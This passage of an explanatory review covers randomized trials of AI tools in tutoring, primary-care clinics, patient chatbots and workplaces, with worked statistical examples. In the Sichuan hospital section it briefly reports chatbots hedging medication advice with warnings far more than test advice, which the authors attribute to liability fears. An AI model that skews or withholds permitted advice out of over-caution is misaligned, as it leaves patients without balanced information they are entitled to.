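Google and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, ran a trial in five secondary schools in the UK. When a pupil's wrong answer revealed a misconception, the platform opened a text chat with a tutor. The trial randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor or an AI that drafted messages for an expert to check before they were sent. Pupils did at least as well with the AI's checked drafts as with a human tutor alone.

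Human tutoring is among the most effective things a school can offer, with average gains of about 0.3 SD, so matching it is a harder test than beating an ordinary lesson. But in the Eedi trial, the platform told pupils their tutor was human even when it was an AI. Pupils who would ignore a chatbot may well answer a person, and the trial cannot show how they would have behaved had they known they were talking to an AI.

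## Trials in clinics and of medical advice

In medicine, as in the Eedi tutoring trial, the AI often advises a professional instead of the person it is supposed to help. The most thoroughly studied example is AI Consult. Penda Health, a chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its electronic patient records. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training plus an internship and treats everything from coughs to chest pain.

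While the officer types up a visit, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem, a yellow bell means it has a suggestion, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The officer has to acknowledge the warning before continuing, but doesn't have to act on it. In an earlier version, officers had to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

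### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits with and without it. (The true total is probably 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) puts the AI group at 20,859 visits, while the tables in the research paper have 20,589, so someone seems to have swapped two digits.)

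A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the AI, rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that, by the panel's standard, about 35% of visits without AI had a diagnostic error and about 57% had a treatment error, so the AI prevented roughly one treatment error in every 14 visits.

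In the first month, Penda's officers with the AI left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as for the other officers, who did not see the alerts. Penda then began coaching officers and showing them how they compared with their colleagues, and the share fell to 20% in the AI group while staying near 40% in the other. As with Gemini in Sierra Leone, the study therefore measured the effect of a package, in this case the AI combined with coaching and comparisons between colleagues.

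For officers in the AI group, the share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues think the officers were learning from the tool, which is encouraging given the evidence that endoscopists who used AI lost skill. But some officers may only have learned to write notes that avoided red alerts.

The main weakness of the study is that the physicians rated notes, and the AI changed how officers wrote them. By the end, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. A fuller note can remove an "error" without any change in treatment. For example, an injection can look like a mistake if the note doesn't mention that the patient is vomiting too much to keep a pill down. The physicians also agreed with each other only a little more than chance would predict (0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is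 perfect agreement), but random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

Patients themselves reported little difference. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the other group were not feeling better. The gap could easily be due to chance, and Penda failed to reach about 61% of patients.

### The trial of patients' recovery

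A second trial, published in 2026, measured recovery much more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They used a form of cluster randomization, randomly assigning 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and counting each patient in the group of the officer who saw them.

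The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or hospital care, or came to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which officers had the AI, and physicians checked every reported failure.

The notes improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that a panel of Kenyan family physicians found the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high in the AI group as in the control group, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% in the control group (94 of 4,654).

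After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. Because failures were rare, this means about 23% fewer failures with the AI, with an interval from 45% fewer to 8% more. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. That figure is the adjusted estimate, and the AI group actually had eight more failures than the control group.

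### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The two groups were spread very unevenly over the clinics. The Kawangware clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, an uneven spread can reverse the overall comparison. Here is an invented example with two clinics and 5,000 patients in each group:

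| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (milder cases) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B (sicker patients) | 70 of 2,000 (3.5%) | 98 of 3,500 (2.8%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 5,000 (2.0%) | 110 of 5,000 (2.2%) |

The AI reduces the failure rate by a fifth at each clinic, but the overall rate is higher with AI because most of the AI group went to the clinic with sicker patients. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion, and the adjustment in the Kenyan trial does roughly that.

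Something similar probably happened at Penda, although Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal or report the number of failures at each clinic. They report that the estimates favored the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so the 14 results are far from independent and provide weaker support than they seem to.

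The adjusted ratio is still the better estimate, for the same reason as in Sierra Leone. Randomizing officers separately within each clinic, as Penda had done in the earlier study, would have left less to adjust for. Missing patients add some further doubt, because the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These are tiny shares of all patients, but they are not negligible compared with about 100 failures per group.

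The trial did not show a benefit, but it came closer to showing that the AI did no harm. The adjusted results correspond to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The researchers set no margin for harmlessness in advance, though the AI would have met one of, say, two extra failures per 1,000. They call the AI "safe" in the abstract but warn in the discussion against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety. Officers also ignored the advice in 23% of the reviewed visits with red alerts, and those in the two groups shared clinics and could pick up habits from one another. Both factors make harmlessness easier to show.

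### How many patients would be enough

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That would be a remarkable achievement for a pop-up window. To find the number of patients needed for a smaller effect, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the failure rates without and with the AI. The number needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

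The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0148 = 0.0344. Dividing by 0.005² gives about 1,375, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 10,800 patients per group.

| What the trial should detect | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| Failures fall from 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 |
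| Failures fall from 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Failures fall from 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,000 |
| Hospitalizations and deaths fall from 0.36% to 0.27% | 61,000 |

These numbers are for trials in which researchers randomize individual patients. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample by 1.5. With the same allowance, detecting a fall to 1.5% takes about 16,200 patients per group, more than three times as many as they had.

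Even that may be optimistic. The earlier study found that AI Consult prevented 13% of treatment errors. If every treatment failure at Penda resulted from such an error, and the AI prevented 13% of the errors that led to failures, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that difference would require 46,000 patients per group, about ten times as many as this trial had, before allowing for clustering. The AI may do better if it mainly catches the worst mistakes. In the earlier study, treatment errors fell by 18% in visits with a red alert about treatment. Still, this trial was too small to be likely to confirm a benefit of the size the earlier results suggested.

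Hospitalizations and deaths matter most, but they are even rarer. In the trial, 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group were hospitalized or died. Detecting a 25% reduction would take about 122,000 patients in total. Simulations run for the researchers also put the number above 100,000, and Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR it would take about 139,000. The team decided not to extend the trial.

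Studying sicker patients would be cheaper. If treatment failed for 20% of them, about 900 patients per group would be enough to detect a one-quarter reduction in failures. The result would apply only to similar patients, but they are also the ones a mistake would harm most.

### Harms that nobody has observed

Independent reviewers concluded that AI Consult had not caused any of the hospitalizations or deaths in the trial. But a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not have appeared among the trial's 4,693 patients, so the risk may not be zero.

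Statisticians have a simple rule for such cases. If the true risk is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent patients is $(1-p)^n$. The highest risk still compatible with the data, at the 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is called the *rule of three*. For 4,693 patients, the upper limit is about one serious harm in 1,560. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the trial cannot rule out some 250 serious harms a year from using the tool in all of them. To show that the risk is below one in 10,000, researchers would have to follow 30,000 patients and find no harm at all.

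The rule also depends on reviewers recognizing harm when they see it. A wrong drug that the AI recommended is easy to trace, but if an officer sees a green tick and stops wondering about a patient's chest pain, the record will look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Bad advice does occur. The physicians reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs connected with red alerts and rated 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

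Counting hospitalizations and deaths from any cause avoids this problem, but there are again too few events for a precise estimate. The odds ratio is 0.77, with an interval of 0.30 to 1.94, so AI Consult might prevent most of these events or nearly double them.

### When better decisions mean better health

If trials that measure health directly need more than 100,000 patients, most evidence about medical AI will have to come from surrogate outcomes, such as the quality of notes and treatment plans. Better notes are good evidence of better health only if they reflect what the clinician did, the clinician's actions affect the course of the illness, and the AI does no harm that is missing from the notes.

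The Penda results give some reason to doubt the first condition. Officers with AI Consult could copy its suggestions into the record, so the physicians who graded their notes were partly grading GPT-4o. When Agweyu and colleagues checked specific kinds of care, they found little improvement. Officers with the AI were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in feverish patients, and they newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% in the control group. Some of these comparisons involve few patients, and none of these differences is statistically significant, but one would expect better treatment plans to produce clearer improvements. The clearest change was a saving of about 15 cents per patient on antibiotics, while running the model cost 4 cents.

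The second condition often fails in primary care because many patients recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Even a real improvement in reasoning may therefore change few outcomes.

A short trial can also miss benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, the boy would have gone home and his cold would probably have cleared up, so his treatment might well have counted as a success by the 14-day measure.

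*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested surrogate measures directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and drafted a treatment plan for each, then received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. A physician examined and treated each patient independently, so no patient's care depended on the AI. The physician later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

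The health workers said that the tool had improved care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians who had seen the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the AI reduced this by only 0.9 percentage points. The interval ran from a reduction of about 4 points to an increase of about 2, which is fairly precise evidence of little or no improvement.

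Three academic physicians then reviewed the paperwork for 59 of the patients, chosen because the treating physician had seen serious problems in the original plan or a large difference between the versions. The two kinds of judge came to different conclusions about the same plans:

| Judgment on the same 59 patients | Academic reviewers | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Change in plans with any error | −16 points | −4 points (not significant) |
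| AI-assisted plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |
| Original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |

The academics' ratings alone would have led to the same conclusion as in Kenya, that the AI clearly improved care. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more treatment. The academics may have been right, since they had more training and untreated high blood pressure does damage over years. Or the treating physicians may have known from talking to these patients that they would not take the pills. We can't determine who was right from 59 unusual cases.

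The laboratory results do not depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. After the AI's feedback, the health workers dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. They also added 42 tests for anemia and urinary infections, two of which were positive. Across the three conditions combined, the AI did not significantly improve how well treatment matched patients' illnesses.

Abaluck and colleagues also looked at whether the health workers filtered the advice. About 53% of the recommended changes would have brought a plan closer to the physician's own. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those they followed were helpful in this sense, only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random. Their review therefore added very little protection, although developers often describe the human who makes the final decision as a safeguard.

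Asking patients does not reliably solve this problem either. In the first Penda study, patients who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterward (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suspect that people are satisfied when they get medicine, whether or not they need it. A company that counted visits to other clinics as a sign of poor care would therefore reward unnecessary prescriptions.

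Surrogate outcomes are most trustworthy when earlier trials have shown that the treatment works. If an AI gets more infants with low oxygen levels onto oxygen, and the records confirm that they received it, that is good evidence that some of them are better off, even without a trial that follows 100,000 patients. A higher grade for a treatment plan is much weaker evidence, especially if the grader never met the patient.

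### Patients who ask a chatbot themselves

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot instead of a clinician. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written with doctors, ranging from a common cold to a brain hemorrhage. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what they would do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024, or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

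| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. A lack of knowledge in the models was therefore not the main obstacle, at least to naming the condition. Participants often left out details the model needed, and small changes of wording, such as saying a headache had developed "suddenly", could greatly change the answer. The chatbots also mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and users struggled to tell them apart. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, the researchers call for testing such systems with real users before they are deployed, like clinical trials of drugs.

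The study is strong evidence against judging medical chatbots by exam scores. Bean and colleagues also tried using software to play the patient, but this did not predict where real people would go wrong. The trial is much weaker evidence about whether someone should consult a chatbot today. Current models are far more capable, and one that asked about the missing details could avoid many of these failures. The participants were also acting, so this was not a field experiment in the sense used here. A person with a real headache knows how it feels and when it began, and has a better reason to keep asking questions than someone reading a scenario for a survey.

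### A chatbot before the appointment

In June 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues randomized 12,498 online appointments at a public hospital in China's Sichuan province (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026). For half of the appointments, the patient received a link to a free medical chatbot, typically about a day before seeing a physician. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of those visits.

The offer nevertheless changed what the physicians did. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Prescriptions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine both fell. Total spending did not change significantly.

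Dividing the 4.6-point fall by the 17% of patients who used the chatbot gives a fall of about 27 points among users. This is a surprisingly large effect for a conversation that was usually one question and one answer. The estimate is too high if the hospital's messages also led some patients who ignored the chatbot to look up their symptoms elsewhere.

The changes in care matched the chatbot's advice. The chatbot attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues sent the same opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six showed the same pattern, recommending tests without reservation in 92% to 99% of mentions and medications in only 10% to 56%.

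Chen and colleagues blame developers' fear of liability, since a company might be sued over a bad drug recommendation but not over an unnecessary blood test. The wide differences between models suggest that design choices matter. But caution about antibiotics is also good medical practice, and the experiment did not vary the models' safety rules, so it cannot establish the developers' motive.

In a patient survey, 84% of respondents who used the chatbot found it very helpful. But only 84.5% of respondents who had been offered it said they would fully follow the physician's advice, compared with about 90% of the others. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those offered the chatbot were less likely to answer. Hospital records showed no difference in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests, so the chatbot may have lowered stated compliance more than actual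 compliance.

Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better or worse off overall, and rightly so, because the results are consistent with either. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so the chatbot may have spared patients useless drugs, and the extra tests may have found illnesses that physicians would have missed. But some patients may have gone without medicine they needed and paid for tests that found nothing, as most of the tests added by the AI in Nigeria did. Patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 points less likely to return within two weeks, but the evidence for this is weak, and people stay away from a hospital both when they recover and when they lose faith in it. To tell whether patients benefited, researchers would need to know which of the missing prescriptions were necessary, what the additional tests found, and how the patients were doing some months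 later.

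## Trials in the workplace

When an employer gives its staff an AI tool, the firm may get more work for the same wages, the worker may get an easier day or better pay, and the customer may get better service. Most workplace trials measure output, which mainly reflects the firm's gain, since a worker who produces 20% more for the same pay and hours may be no better off. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes trials that measure how long workers took to complete a task, how independent evaluators rated the result, or both.

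*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* pooled the best-known coding trials, three field experiments with 4,867 software developers at three companies. Developers who used an early AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. This was good evidence that the tool increased the number of completed tasks, but not of how large the increase was. The result is now mostly of historical interest because developers have moved on to agents that write whole features.

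The count is also an imperfect measure of work done. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that a developer with AI may split the same job into smaller pieces, or write longer code that does the same thing. The 26% figure alone also doesn't show whether the developers earned more or went home earlier, or whether the software improved for its users.

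### Faster chats, the same problems

A trial at the Chinese company Alibaba did measure results for customers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer-service agents on Taobao, the company's shopping site, all in their first year. The agents dealt with refunds, exchanges and late deliveries by text, often in two or three chats at once. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 randomly chosen agents had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it. They could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it, and they used it in about 22% of chats.

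Agents with access identified the problem 8.2% faster, saving about three seconds, and finished the chat 1.1% faster, saving about six seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Customers' average rating rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The share of rated chats that got one or two stars fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 35%.

Customers' problems were no more likely to stay solved, however. About 38% of customers came back with the same issue within three days, and the AI's estimated effect on this share was zero, with a confidence interval of about 0.4 percentage points on either side. Because the estimate draws on 2.56 million chats, it is evidence of no difference, unlike the insignificant result in the Kenyan clinics. Ni and colleagues attribute this to Alibaba's rules about what agents could offer, which stayed the same. The assistant could help an agent explain a refund decision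 sooner and more clearly, but it couldn't improve the decision.

These figures are intention-to-treat effects. Access raised use by about 25 percentage points, so the estimated effects of using the assistant in every chat are about four times as large. The estimated increase in the rating is then 0.18 points, and the estimated effect on repeat contacts is still zero.

Alibaba therefore saved a few seconds per chat, and customers gained some convenience because they wrote shorter messages and sent fewer photographs as evidence. The day after the trial ended, the company gave the assistant to all its agents, so nobody can compare the two groups over a longer period.

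### Correct answers that nobody looks up

Nava, a company that builds software for public services, developed a chatbot to help caseworkers with the rules for public benefits such as food assistance. In a randomized trial in Los Angeles, 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions, and some of them saw AI-generated replies. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases.

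A separate 14-week pilot gave the chatbot to 61 caseworkers at six organizations for their daily work, and their use of it tended to decline. Nava lists several reasons. Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the tool existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, or preferred the official websites. The chatbot couldn't list nearby shelters. Its answers also carried no date, so caseworkers feared passing on outdated rules.

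Falling use is not always a bad sign, since caseworkers who know the answer don't need a chatbot. But it limits what an agency can conclude from the accuracy result. In the trial, the AI's reply appeared on the screen, while on the job caseworkers had to remember to ask for it. If a caseworker asks about one typical question in ten, a 40% improvement shrinks to 4% across all her questions. Accuracy is also a surrogate outcome, since families care about whether they get the benefits they are entitled to.

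### Slower, but feeling faster

In early 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial that avoided the problem of counting tasks. They paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to do their ordinary work on large open-source projects. Each programmer listed real tasks, typically of up to two hours, and predicted how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. Because the programmers listed their tasks first, using AI could not change what counted as a task.

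The outcome was the change in working time,

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1.$$

Over 246 tasks, $S$ came out at +19%, so developers took longer when they were allowed to use AI. The interval runs from +2% to +39%. (The raw averages differ by 34%, but the coin had assigned slightly harder tasks to AI, and the 19% adjusts for this.)

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed the saving had been 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

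The developers' forecasts for individual tasks were fairly accurate, and the 19% comes from the hours they recorded. They went wrong in comparing those hours with how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which nobody observes. Remembering the moment when a tool produced fifty lines of working code is easier than adding up the minutes spent correcting the next fifty.

Screen recordings help explain the delay. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They had also worked on their projects for five years on average and had knowledge of the code that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The models they tested, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are also long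 out of date.

The developers may still have benefited. Some found that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using the editor the researchers had given them. A person might reasonably accept slower work if it is also less tiring. The evidence for this benefit is thin, but if it is real, a measure of speed would miss it, and employers would get less work done as a result of the slowdown.

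Workers' own estimates have since become much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the typical respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Typical estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may not have needed one.

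There are reasons to discount even the lower figures. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

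Company records are also inconclusive. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than double what individual researchers achieve. That may well be true, but the argument starts from the amount of code, which AI can inflate, and relies on an economic model to convert it into an amount of useful work.

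### Control groups that refuse to form

METR began repeating the trial with newer tools in August 2025. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). It also said that these estimates were unreliable and probably understated the time saved.

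METR's trial ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One wrote, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed". Some were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

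To see how this biases the result, suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks. Sixty are small fixes that take two hours with or without AI, and 40 are large jobs that take six hours without AI and three with it. The coin splits each kind evenly.

| Tasks in the data | Average hours without AI | Average hours with AI | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks | 3.60 | 2.40 | 33% |
| Developers hold back half of the large jobs | 3.00 | 2.25 | 25% |
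| They also abandon half of the large jobs that they have to do without AI | 2.57 | 2.25 | 12.5% |

When developers hold back large jobs, the trial omits the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so the measured average saving falls. The 25% figure is still valid for the tasks developers submitted, because those tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

Abandoning tasks after random assignment is a more serious problem. The group without AI loses some of its slowest tasks, so its average time drops, while the group with AI keeps all of its large tasks. The two groups no longer contain the same mixture of work, so the 12.5% is not the true saving on any set of tasks. METR's method adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take, which should correct part of the problem, but no adjustment can recover the tasks that developers never submitted.

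The results are even less reliable if the people who save the most time with AI refuse to join the trial, because their savings are then missing from every row of the table. Agents also make time harder to measure, because a developer can work on something else while the agent runs. If she counts all of that time toward the first task, the AI will look slower than it was.

This argument assumes that developers know where AI helps them most, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that. Developers might be withholding tasks on which AI only feels fast. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) checked this with METR's data. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. So developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps them most, although TFD gives no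 measure of uncertainty and chose the one-hour cutoff after trying others.

TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped the missing ones about as much as it did in the most favorable cases in the data. This raised the overall time saving from 6% to about 20%. The assumptions were chosen to favor a large effect, and TFD doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. METR's belief that AI was speeding these developers up by early 2026 is reasonable, but neither the trial nor the reanalysis can show by how much.

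Researchers will have trouble forming a control group for any tool that people have come to depend on. Alibaba formed one easily in 2024 because none of its agents had used the assistant before. Once a company has given a tool to everyone, researchers have to take it away from some people, and those who value it most are the least likely to agree to give it up.

A trial that takes a tool away also measures something different from one that introduces it. A programmer who has used agents for a year may have become slower at writing code by hand. A trial that forbids AI for a month would compare her speed with AI to her out-of-practice speed without it, and could find a large benefit even if she is no faster than she was before she used AI. This bias runs in the opposite direction to METR's. The right comparison for a long-time user is with how she would be doing if she had never had the tool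 and had kept her old skills.

METR is considering several other designs. It could run shorter experiments and pay more, or assign everyone the same tasks so that nobody can withhold the ones they dread. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all their tasks or none. This would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer people would agree to take part.

Another option is to let everyone keep the AI and vary how they use it. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, did this with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot. Some pairs had to discuss a plan by video call and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. They produced worse documents, and far fewer of them, than pairs who worked as they liked. But many couldn't get the call to work, and the control group met in the morning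 while the treated group met in the afternoon, so the time of day may explain some of the difference. Even without these flaws, such a trial can only help an employer choose between ways of using AI, not show whether staff are better off having it, since both groups have it.

### Averages that hide losers

A trial in Kenya shows how an average effect near zero can hide harm to some users. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. They gave about half the owners a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The control group got a standard business guide, but only one owner mentioned it when describing changes to the business, so the trial in effect compared AI advice with no advice.

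Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed the owners four times about revenue and profit. The average effect was 0.05 SD, with an interval of -0.06 to 0.16. They had planned in advance to look separately at businesses that started above and below the median:

| Businesses | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half | +0.19 | -0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |
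| Weaker half | -0.09 | -0.15 to -0.03 | -8% |

The average effect of 0.05 is the mean of a gain of 0.19 for the stronger half of the businesses and a loss of 0.09 for the weaker half. The loss is better established than the gain, because only the interval for the loss excludes zero.

A reader who saw only the average might have concluded that the assistant was at worst a waste of time. If the researchers had set a margin of 0.07 SD for harmlessness, the assistant would have counted as harmless, even though the estimated loss for half of the owners was larger than that. Losses can be even harder to see in total income. If a business that earns 10,000 shillings a month loses 8% and one that earns 40,000 gains 15%, their combined income rises by about 10%, even though the poorer owner is 800 shillings a month worse off.

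Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar answers, and a model trained on the text of their questions couldn't tell the two groups apart. They differed in what they did with the suggestions, of which each owner received roughly two dozen on average. Weaker owners with the AI were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising, which cost money and may bring in no extra customers. Stronger owners chose suggestions that suited their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Otis and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results, so the explanation is plausible rather than tested. It fits the finding from the Nigerian clinics, where health workers were barely better than chance at picking out the helpful recommendations.

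Two months is a short time, and some of the advertising may have paid off later. A current model might also prompt an owner for her margins before suggesting a discount. But better advice only helps people who can tell which parts apply to them, and the owners who most needed help seem to have been worst at this.

At Alibaba the pattern was the reverse. Ni and colleagues ranked agents by their customer ratings in the month before the trial and estimated the effect of access for each fifth:

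| Agents by earlier rating | Share of chats in which they used the AI | Effect on rating (1–5 scale) | Effect on repeat contacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 39% | +0.81 | 0.0 |
| Second | 25% | +0.19 | -0.1 |
| Middle | 22% | +0.08 | -0.2 |
| Fourth | 18% | -0.02 | -0.3 |
| Strongest fifth | 18% | -0.28 | +0.9 |

The estimated effect of 0.81 is probably too high. Agents were ranked on about 37 ratings each, so some were at the bottom partly because of an unlucky month. Their ratings would have recovered anyway, and those of lucky agents at the top would have slipped, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Comparing the weakest agents who had AI with the weakest who didn't would cancel this out, but the published model allows only one trend over time for agents of all levels. The average for the weakest agents with AI rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, so an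 effect of 0.81 would mean that none of the rise was recovery that would have happened without the AI.

The same problem exaggerates the harm to the best agents, though some of it may be real, because their customers also came back more often, a measure the ranking didn't use. Those agents replied more slowly late in the chat, after the assistant's role was over, and seem to have spent more time in other conversations. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a routine that already worked well. In an earlier natural experiment, the rollout of an assistant at a call center, less skilled agents also gained the most, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. The Kenyan estimates don't have this problem, because Otis and colleagues compared weaker businesses with other weaker businesses.

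The results of the two trials may differ because the work required different amounts of judgment. At Alibaba the AI proposed one next step within fixed procedures, and a struggling agent could do well by clicking "send". In Kenya an owner had to decide which of many ideas was worth her money. An employer therefore can't assume that AI will help the weakest workers most, or that nobody will be worse off. To find out, a trial has to define the groups in advance and include enough people in each.

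### Pay, stress, skill and job security

The Kenyan owners kept their own profits, so that trial measured something close to pay. Employees' pay is much less closely tied to business results, and METR notes that employers capture most of the value when AI makes an employee more productive. Firms have good reason to track their own results, such as sales in the online retail experiments in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), but an employee can't tell from those results whether to welcome the tool.

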